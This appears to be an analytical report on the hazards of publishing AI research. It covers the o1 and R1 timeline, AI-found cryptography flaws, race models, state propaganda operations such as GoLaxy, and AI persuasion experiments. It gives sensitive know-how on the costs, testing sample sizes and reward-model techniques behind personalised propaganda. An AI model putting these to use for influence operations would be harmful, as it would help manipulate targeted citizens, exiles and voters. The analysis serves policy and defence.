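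Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers, and a modest research effort became a national priority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then its spies had supplied detailed information about the American design, so the news of Hiroshima doesn't fully explain the speed. The bombing had shown that the weapon worked and what it could do to a city, which made a Soviet program look both more likely to succeed and more valuable if it did.

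### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The company also published charts showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

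OpenAI did not publish the exact training algorithm, the practice problems or the way it scored answers. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, though the company released a handful of complete examples. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement and released R1 after 130 days, on January 20, 2025. Its paper described an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any human-written examples of reasoning. Training rewarded it only for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. On the same mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training.

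DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI graded each step of the reasoning, or had the model search through a branching tree of possible next steps. DeepSeek reported trying both with little success. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce this result, but not which version of it to use.

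The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped other labs. Alibaba and Google released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and Moonshot released one in the same week as DeepSeek's R1. But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 and applied it to mathematics. The press had also reported rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI since late 2023. DeepSeek was already working in the right area, so the announcement probably gave it a reason to spend more there and to keep going when early results were poor.

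Copying may have contributed too. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek could not easily have collected o1's reasoning in bulk, because OpenAI had hidden it. The announcement of o1 plausibly brought R1 forward by some months, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done without it.

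### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them. No such machine exists yet, but the US standards agency NIST has already approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems.

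On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published AI-written research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. The main attack is theoretical, and Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, although they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Full publication was reasonable because nobody could yet carry out the attack and other researchers could check the work.

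Other findings were more sensitive. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. It told the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster and published a list of older methods to find and remove. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed the government's guidance.

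None of these statements named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the alarm by posting, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The warning was unusual enough to attract attention by itself. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

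On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". The same day, NIST said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones.

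According to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), the *Financial Times* had by then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the findings. The companies confirmed this on December 5 in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

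The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 rather than over several years.

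### How outsiders narrowed the search

Within hours of the NSA's announcement, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out which algorithms it concerned. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) starts from the list of methods to remove, which included the smaller, most common versions of elliptic-curve cryptography but not the larger versions or RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web, and RSA is the other main family of methods. The NSA had also dropped its usual objection to combining old and new methods, which suggested that it was in a hurry. Valsorda concluded that the common elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought. He also concluded that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the NSA had not mentioned any progress in building quantum ones.

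Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the same list shows. The NSA's earlier guidance had already approved only the larger curves and RSA, so its new list would probably have looked the same with or without a new attack, and should not change anyone's mind about whether one exists. Hurst suspects that the NSA is urging haste for a more ordinary reason, which is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its own systems change.

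In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possible explanations: a new attack for ordinary computers, a better algorithm for quantum computers, or a better way for quantum computers to correct their errors. Postlethwaite saw no public evidence favouring any of them. Two days later, the companies tried to reassure people with a joint statement that placed the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which ruled out error correction and left two explanations.

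Leaks revealed more than inference had. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, made much the same inference as Valsorda, then added on December 3 that a reliable source had said one common curve was broken. Schneier explains that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. By December 5 the rumours included a figure for how much weaker the curves were. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates that if the figure is right, breaking one key might still cost about $100 million, with a plausible range of $10 million to $1 billion. The figure is only a rumour, but that cost would fit Whitehouse's view that states could exploit the discovery and criminals could not.

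Precautions can also be clues. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) notes that Google plans to have Chrome stop trusting some keys based on P-256, one of the suspected curves, in March 2027. The post also quotes a report that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography and had named four areas to avoid. Once that list leaked, outsiders could see where OpenAI thought AI might succeed. This is an attention hazard, though probably a small one, because any cryptographer would have named the same four areas.

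A foreign laboratory could learn something even from the word "separately" in the joint statement. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such flaws are fairly easy for a strong model to find. If they are, any laboratory that looks has a 60 percent chance of finding one, and if they aren't, the chance is 5 percent. Before the news, it would rate its own chance at 10.5 percent (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05). Its estimate should rise to about 36 percent if it hears that one laboratory has succeeded, and to about 57 percent if it hears that two have succeeded independently. These figures are invented, and they assume that the foreign laboratory has an equally good model and that nobody else tried and failed, but a second success does suggest that the first was not just luck.

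### Announcing a flaw without naming it

The main reason to announce a flaw without identifying it is that defenders can often start work before they know which algorithm it affects. Valsorda and Hurst disagree about what the NSA knew, but both tell organisations to move to post-quantum methods quickly. A warning that didn't identify the flaw would have been almost useless if every possible flaw had required a different repair.

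Waiting to upgrade encryption is also risky. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later, so a message sent today may be exposed even if its sender upgrades next year. Upgrades are slow, too. Hurst cites a security improvement to the internet's address system that the US government told its agencies to adopt by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal websites without it.

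Even complete silence might not have kept the flaw secret. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all suddenly replaced the same kind of encryption without explanation, outsiders would have inferred that it was flawed, as Flyorov inferred from the missing physics papers that the Americans were working on a bomb.

The case against the announcement is that it revealed to hostile states that strong AI models can find such weaknesses, and gave them a good idea of where to look. It also left organisations with limited staff not knowing which systems to repair first. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, whereas Valsorda thought RSA might be acceptable for the time being.

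Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the people who knew the facts had apparently promised to keep them secret, so they could not correct mistakes in public. Soghoian fears that people will rush to upgrade the world's computers and cause new failures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of security companies soared.

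The warning seems right, because the remedy was available and did not depend on the details. The refusal to name the algorithms is harder to defend. It kept the names from experts for a few hours at most, if Valsorda's guess is correct, while everyone else remained confused for days. There may be a good reason for it that outsiders can't see. For example, the full list might show a skilled mathematician how the attack works. The authorities could have avoided some of the panic by issuing one agreed statement on December 2 instead of several over four days.

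Some officials want to prevent further discoveries. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA is also considering tighter restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI replied in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that early discovery gives defenders time. Schneier expects OpenAI's halt to help only for a few months, until open models catch up. That delay would cover most of the two companies' own move to post-quantum methods, but it would do little for organisations working to Britain's timetable, which gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

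### News about how capable a rival is

A published benchmark score can raise risk even if it doesn't help anyone build anything. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers who learn they are behind may cut corners on safety.

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically as a race to build powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the best combination of ability and speed wins, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster for everyone. They found that the danger grows when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. Their result became a standard argument for not publicizing progress.

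Emery-Xu, Park and Trager showed that it holds only in some races. Their model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compares races where capabilities are unknown to everyone, where each competitor knows only its own, and where all capabilities are public. The model also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance increases the chance of winning. A slight lead guarantees a win in a fully decisive race but makes one only a little more likely in a less decisive race.

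When public information shows competitors that they are far apart, they tend to compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the others have little hope of catching up. They may cut corners if they learn that they are close, since a small sacrifice of safety could win the race. The invented figures below show how the balance between these effects can change. They give the chance of disaster in two races, assuming that a wide gap and a narrow gap are equally likely.

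| Race | Rivals don't know the gap | They learn it is wide | They learn it is narrow | Average if they learn the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very decisive | 30% | 15% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Less decisive | 20% | 5% | 25% | 15% |

In the very decisive race, the corner-cutting after bad news outweighs the relief after good news, so public information makes disaster more likely. In the less decisive race, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, and public information makes everyone safer on average. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager confirm Armstrong and colleagues' warning for very decisive races but find the opposite for less decisive ones. They also find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the assumptions they tried.

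Their last result is that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's carelessness contributes more to a disaster, relative to the winner's. Each competitor then bears only part of the consequences of its own choices, so it has less reason to be careful.

The model is hard to apply to real AI companies because nobody knows how decisive their race is. If the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, the race is very decisive, and even a table of benchmark scores could be harmful. If rivals can catch up within months and share the market, publishing the scores may calm them. A company also can't get the benefits by announcing only wide gaps, because once its rivals noticed the pattern, they would take its silence as a sign that the gap was narrow.

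## How published know-how could help a government build personalised propaganda

The authoritarian government that sends every citizen tailored propaganda is a hypothetical example, but several real governments and their contractors have tried to use AI for propaganda. Leaks and company investigations have revealed a fair amount about how they did it.

The argument that published know-how could give such a government a new capability has five premises:

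1. The government wants propaganda fitted to each person.
2. It lacks a part that this requires, and could not soon make or buy it.
3. Published know-how supplies that part.
4. The government has everything else: data on people, computing power, staff, and channels for reaching its audience.
5. The resulting propaganda does harm that defenders cannot cheaply undo.

The argument works only if all its premises are true of the same government, which must be able to build most of the system but need published know-how for the rest. China could probably make any technical part it lacks, while a poor dictatorship lacks so many parts that one more publication would still leave it well short of a working system.

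### The parts of the system

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, lists four things a propagandist needs: a capable language model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience the message can influence. Personalised propaganda also requires a profile of each person and a way to find out which messages work on whom.

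| Part | What published know-how can supply | What the government must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Methods for inferring opinions from what people write | The posts, messages and official records |
| Language model | Weights that are ready to run | Computers, and somebody to set them up |
| Software linking the parts | Designs and code | Engineers who can adapt them |
| Message testing | Experimental methods and earlier results | People to test on |
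| Distribution | Some knowledge of how platforms spot fake accounts | Accounts that survive, or control of the media |

Writing the messages is now the easy part of a propaganda campaign. In *AI Propaganda Factories*, Olejnik (2025) used a powerful laptop and freely available models to write political comments in the voices of invented people. A second model on the same laptop graded the drafts. Each character's opinions and tone stayed consistent, and the characters' instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The experiment didn't test whether readers would believe the comments.

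The cost of computing probably wouldn't stop a government either. Suppose it sends ten million people one message a day, and for each message the model reads and writes 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them in the person's profile. That makes 13 billion tokens a day. If running an open-weight model costs 50 cents per million tokens, generating the messages costs $6,500 a day, or about $2.4 million a year.

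Testing is harder because it requires many people. Suppose opinion on some question is evenly split, and the government wants to know whether one message shifts it by a percentage point more than another. About 39,000 people would have to see each message for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. For a five-point difference, about 1,600 would be enough. The government has to test each type of reader separately, so the total grows quickly as it tailors messages to more types. Clicks and likes are easier to measure than opinions, but people can click on or like a message without changing their minds.

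Many governments already collect data that could be used to profile people. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, cites Russia's interception system and a Chinese platform in Xinjiang that combines camera, wifi and checkpoint records to flag "risky" people, among other examples. It also describes bulk data collection in two democracies, Britain and France.

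### GoLaxy

The best-documented attempt to build the whole system is by GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed its internal documents in August 2025 and have released them as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson). Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company, although the documents indicate that it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

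GoLaxy's plan closely matches the first premise. According to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company claimed in the papers that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could target individual internet users and reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the company collects people's social media posts, builds profiles from them, and uses AI personas (invented online people) to engage the targets and adapt to them. Defense One reports that the files held profiles of at least 117 American lawmakers and more than 2,000 other public figures.

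GoLaxy seems to have built much less than this. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) studied the leaked papers alongside procurement records and Chinese company websites. Ohlberg found that GoLaxy's fully autonomous systems, which write and spread comments without human help, were still largely in testing. The fake accounts in its files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had also struggled to create fake people on platforms such as Facebook, and it was short of money. A contractor has reason to exaggerate to its clients, so GoLaxy's complaints about these problems are more believable than its claims about GoPro.

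In an interview with Lawfare, the Vanderbilt researchers connected GoLaxy with operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and at Taiwan, but the public evidence doesn't show how many people those operations influenced. The profiles of American lawmakers show that GoLaxy was interested in them, but there is no evidence in the profiles that it ever contacted them.

GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek is the closest public evidence for the third premise. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the company used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) adds that GoLaxy's platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and with the supercomputers of Sugon, a Chinese company that had invested in GoLaxy. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, years after the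 Hong Kong operation, so the open weights improved a system that GoLaxy had already begun to build.

DeepSeek, like GoLaxy, is Chinese, so even if it had kept R1's weights private, a contractor with GoLaxy's connections could probably have bought access, or officials could have arranged it. Secrecy at an American laboratory would have mattered only to the extent that DeepSeek had learned from American publications.

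Still, free model weights are most useful to organisations that are short of money, and even a powerful state has many poorly resourced ones. Ohlberg describes a crowded market in which thousands of Chinese government bodies buy services for monitoring and steering public opinion. Even small cities with little international exposure want their suppliers to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts. A city propaganda office, or the small firm that serves it, may gain a capability from a publication even if China's best laboratories learn nothing from it.

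### States that run open-weight models themselves

OpenAI learned of a much larger Chinese effort because a person linked to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports about it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators.

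In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The campaign reached almost nobody. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, since the user said the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Premise 4 failed because the operators had no reliable channel to Japanese voters, even though the state had plenty of staff and its own models.

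Audience size is a poor measure of the harm to dissidents, though. The user's reports also described pressuring dissidents' families, targeting their mental health, and setting up a website with personal information about more than 20 of them. A threat only has to reach one person to work, so personalised intimidation may satisfy the fifth premise even if personalised persuasion doesn't. Deleting a fake account also doesn't undo the fear it has caused.

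Russian-linked propagandists have also run their own models. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, was using "uncensored" models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines rather than relying on Western AI companies. The network built hundreds of sites to supply Western audiences with large amounts of invented news. The sites had few regular readers, but some of their false stories spread widely when popular pro-Russian accounts repeated them. CopyCop shows that a state-linked group will use open weights when it can, but it is not an example of personalisation because it wrote for whole countries.

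There may be many more such cases, because no AI company can monitor a model that a ministry runs on its own computers. Olejnik therefore expects the most serious operations to be missing from AI companies' threat reports. The Chinese case became known only because someone with local models also used ChatGPT for office work.

### Operations that used hosted access

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia. Both groups hid their location with VPNs, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

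The Russians wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They set up a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used it mostly to write reports to their superiors.

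The operators said they impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hate. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish news report about it. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads, the highest rating it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

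The Iranian group wanted foreign publications to run its articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI could not identify the group, which may have been a company working for hire.

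Neither operation tailored messages to individual members of the public. The Russians could have done most of the work without AI, and OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Iranians, however, lacked English good enough for editors to publish. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years ago. The Iranians got that English from a hosted product, so they didn't need any published research.

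Other governments have used hosted models to choose targets. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Chinese officials used Anthropic's Claude to judge the political sensitivity of people's posts and pick candidates for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. The same analysis could supply profiles for propaganda. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced other state-sponsored surveillance to Iran and west Africa, so governments far from the leading AI laboratories also want these tools.

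The state propaganda institutions that Anthropic caught were using its weaker models, so they didn't need its best ones. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that only one of its misuse cases involved its strongest classes of model, and that was a case of illicit distillation. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

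### Making the part or buying it

Strong states have their own researchers, which weakens the second premise. GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute, so the company has little need to learn social media analysis from a foreign conference paper. Ohlberg nevertheless argues that Western universities should not contribute knowledge to this work, and should consider the academy's research on mass persuasion when choosing Chinese partners. That advice makes sense for joint projects that pass on data or practical skill, but it would achieve much less if it only kept Chinese researchers from reading papers that anyone can download.

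A government without such researchers may be able to hire somebody else's. OpenAI found a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, drafting plans to sell covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. TRS, a Chinese company that monitors public opinion and offers election forecasts, works with Huawei to expand through Huawei's overseas sales channels. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who were probably employees of a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments.

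Withholding a paper from a ruler's engineers achieves nothing if the ruler can buy the whole system. But the market can also make a publication more harmful, because sellers read papers too. A publication that halves a contractor's costs could let it sell to governments that couldn't afford its services before. To judge a publication's effect, we would have to know whether it helps the sellers, and GoLaxy's shortage of money suggests that some of them still need help.

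### Simply using a hosted model

The Iranian case seems to show that a government can use ChatGPT instead of relying on published know-how, and that may well be enough for a short campaign abroad. But a permanent system at home would make the government depend on a foreign company that could read its requests, refuse them, close its accounts and make its activities public. Sending millions of citizens' profiles to an American company would also reveal the government's own secrets.

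Open weights remove these risks. They also make hosted safeguards less useful. In the Takaichi campaign, for example, ChatGPT's refusal barely slowed the operators down. A friendly government's AI company might be willing to host the system instead, but the government running the propaganda would still depend on a foreign provider.

### Control of the media

The most serious objection is that a dictatorship gains more from controlling the media than from clever messages. In an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study censorship and propaganda in China, were sceptical about mass persuasion. Pan argued that people's attention remains the limit however much text machines produce, and doubted that the effects found in experiments would survive where many sides compete to persuade. Roberts said that studies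 of targeting had not shown huge effects so far. (The persuasion experiments are the subject of the next section.)

A finding from OpenAI's Rybar investigation supports Pan's point about attention. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets had different wording, so this isn't a clean experiment, but account size probably mattered far more than the quality of the writing.

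At home, a government can also control which AI models its citizens can use and how those models answer, so it has less need to send them unsolicited messages. China blocks ChatGPT and requires models on its domestic market to censor their answers. Pan described asking DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall and seeing the whole conversation disappear when it reached Mao Zedong.

This objection refutes the simplest version of the argument, in which a paper on tailored messages lets a dictator control a whole population. It does not refute a weaker version, in which the government targets only a few people. A government that wanted to discourage 500 organisers would not need to win the attention of the other ten million people. Roberts pointed out that targeting could have little effect on average and still matter for a few really important people. Truex raised the possibility of a message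 that persuades a particular citizen to stay away from a protest. Pan thought this was coming, and wondered whether it would make repression even less visible than it is now.

### Propaganda at home and abroad

A government has the best channels for reaching its own citizens, but it may have poor information about what they think, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions. Roberts cited work by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who argues that self-censorship leaves a government's AI with too few examples of dissent to learn from, and that the AI may then fail in a crisis when people suddenly speak up. Bostrom similarly remarked that what people had written before a dictatorship would be most useful to the dictator. Profiles of citizens who have always lived under censorship may show where they go and whom they know, but say much less about what would change their minds.

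Foreigners say more of what they think, so their public posts make better profiles, but reaching them is difficult. Ohlberg quotes GoLaxy describing Western platforms as "uncontrolled overseas environments". The company cannot censor anyone there, and the platforms look for fake accounts. To avoid detection, GoLaxy had to make each persona behave more like a real person, which takes more effort and makes the operation harder to expand. Language models do help with the shortage of staff who know foreign languages well.

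Exiles are an unusual audience because a government may have both good information on them and a way to reach them. It knows their language, it may hold their old records, and their relatives may still live under its control. The exiles also post freely and use ordinary messaging apps. If a government wanted to spend ten minutes a day talking with each of 3,000 exiles, it would need 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. China can assign 300 operators to a single province, so it could manage this without AI. A mid-sized autocracy might struggle to find 63 people who are discreet and write well, but it could probably find five to supervise a model.

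| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | Lacks little that research could supply | Lacks trusted accounts and an audience, which AI research does not supply |
| Mid-sized autocracy | May lack a model it controls and engineers to connect it to its records | Lacks staff and languages, which a model supplies, but usually lacks an audience too, except among exiles |

### Where the argument fits

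The argument applies best to a mid-sized autocracy with competent engineers and good records on its people but no leading AI laboratory. Such a government would most plausibly target exiles, journalists and organisers, whom it can identify by name. The argument applies poorly to China's national government, although it may apply to some of the local offices and contractors that work for it. It also applies poorly to attempts to change the opinions of a large foreign population, since the operations that spread furthest did so through real media outlets and existing political quarrels.

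Papers on training very large models matter little here, because such a government would not train one. Open weights matter much more, but the government can already download several suitable models. Another general-purpose open model would add little unless it ran on much cheaper computers or handled a language that earlier open models write badly.

Ready-made software that connects personal records to a model and tests the results would save scarce engineering time, though AI agents are making such software easier to write. Detailed published data on which messages change the behaviour of which kinds of people would probably help this government most. The government could not easily collect such data itself, because some tests need tens of thousands of participants, but a social media company or an AI laboratory could collect it in the ordinary course of business. The data's value to the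 government would depend on how much more effective messages become when they are tailored.

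## Whether personalised AI propaganda changes minds

There is strong evidence that AI text persuades people, and in written conversation AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans. Tailoring the text to each person seems to add much less. People who cite experiments on AI persuasion often fail to separate these three effects.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

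A conversation with a model that knew nothing about the participant moved the average rating by 8.5 points. For example, someone who would otherwise have answered 40 might answer 48.5. This doesn't mean that 8.5 percent of people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Average shift without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 |
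| A reward model picks each reply (open-weight models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A reward model picks each reply (closed models) | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |

A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

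The figure for computing power is projected from the trend across 17 models, and a developer's post-training choices can have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Many of these gains seem to come from packing more checkable claims into the conversation. When models did this, they persuaded people more and also tended to get more of the claims wrong. But telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist who wants the most persuasive chatbot may therefore end up spreading a lot of false information without intending to.

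Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which about six minutes of conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, still considerably more than campaign video advertisements usually do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

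### AI against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, by 5.6 points more than the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Most of the debaters later spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

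The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. A state with hundreds of paid operators and a library of ready-made arguments might close some of the gap without AI.

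Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. Changing how somebody votes or whether they join a protest would be a much larger effect.

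### What personal data adds

Early studies of AI tailoring had conflicting results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested 1,788 people and found that personalised messages from ChatGPT had more influence than generic ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political advertisements matched to the reader's personality, but they measured how persuasive people rated the advertisements. People may call a message persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two outcomes separately.

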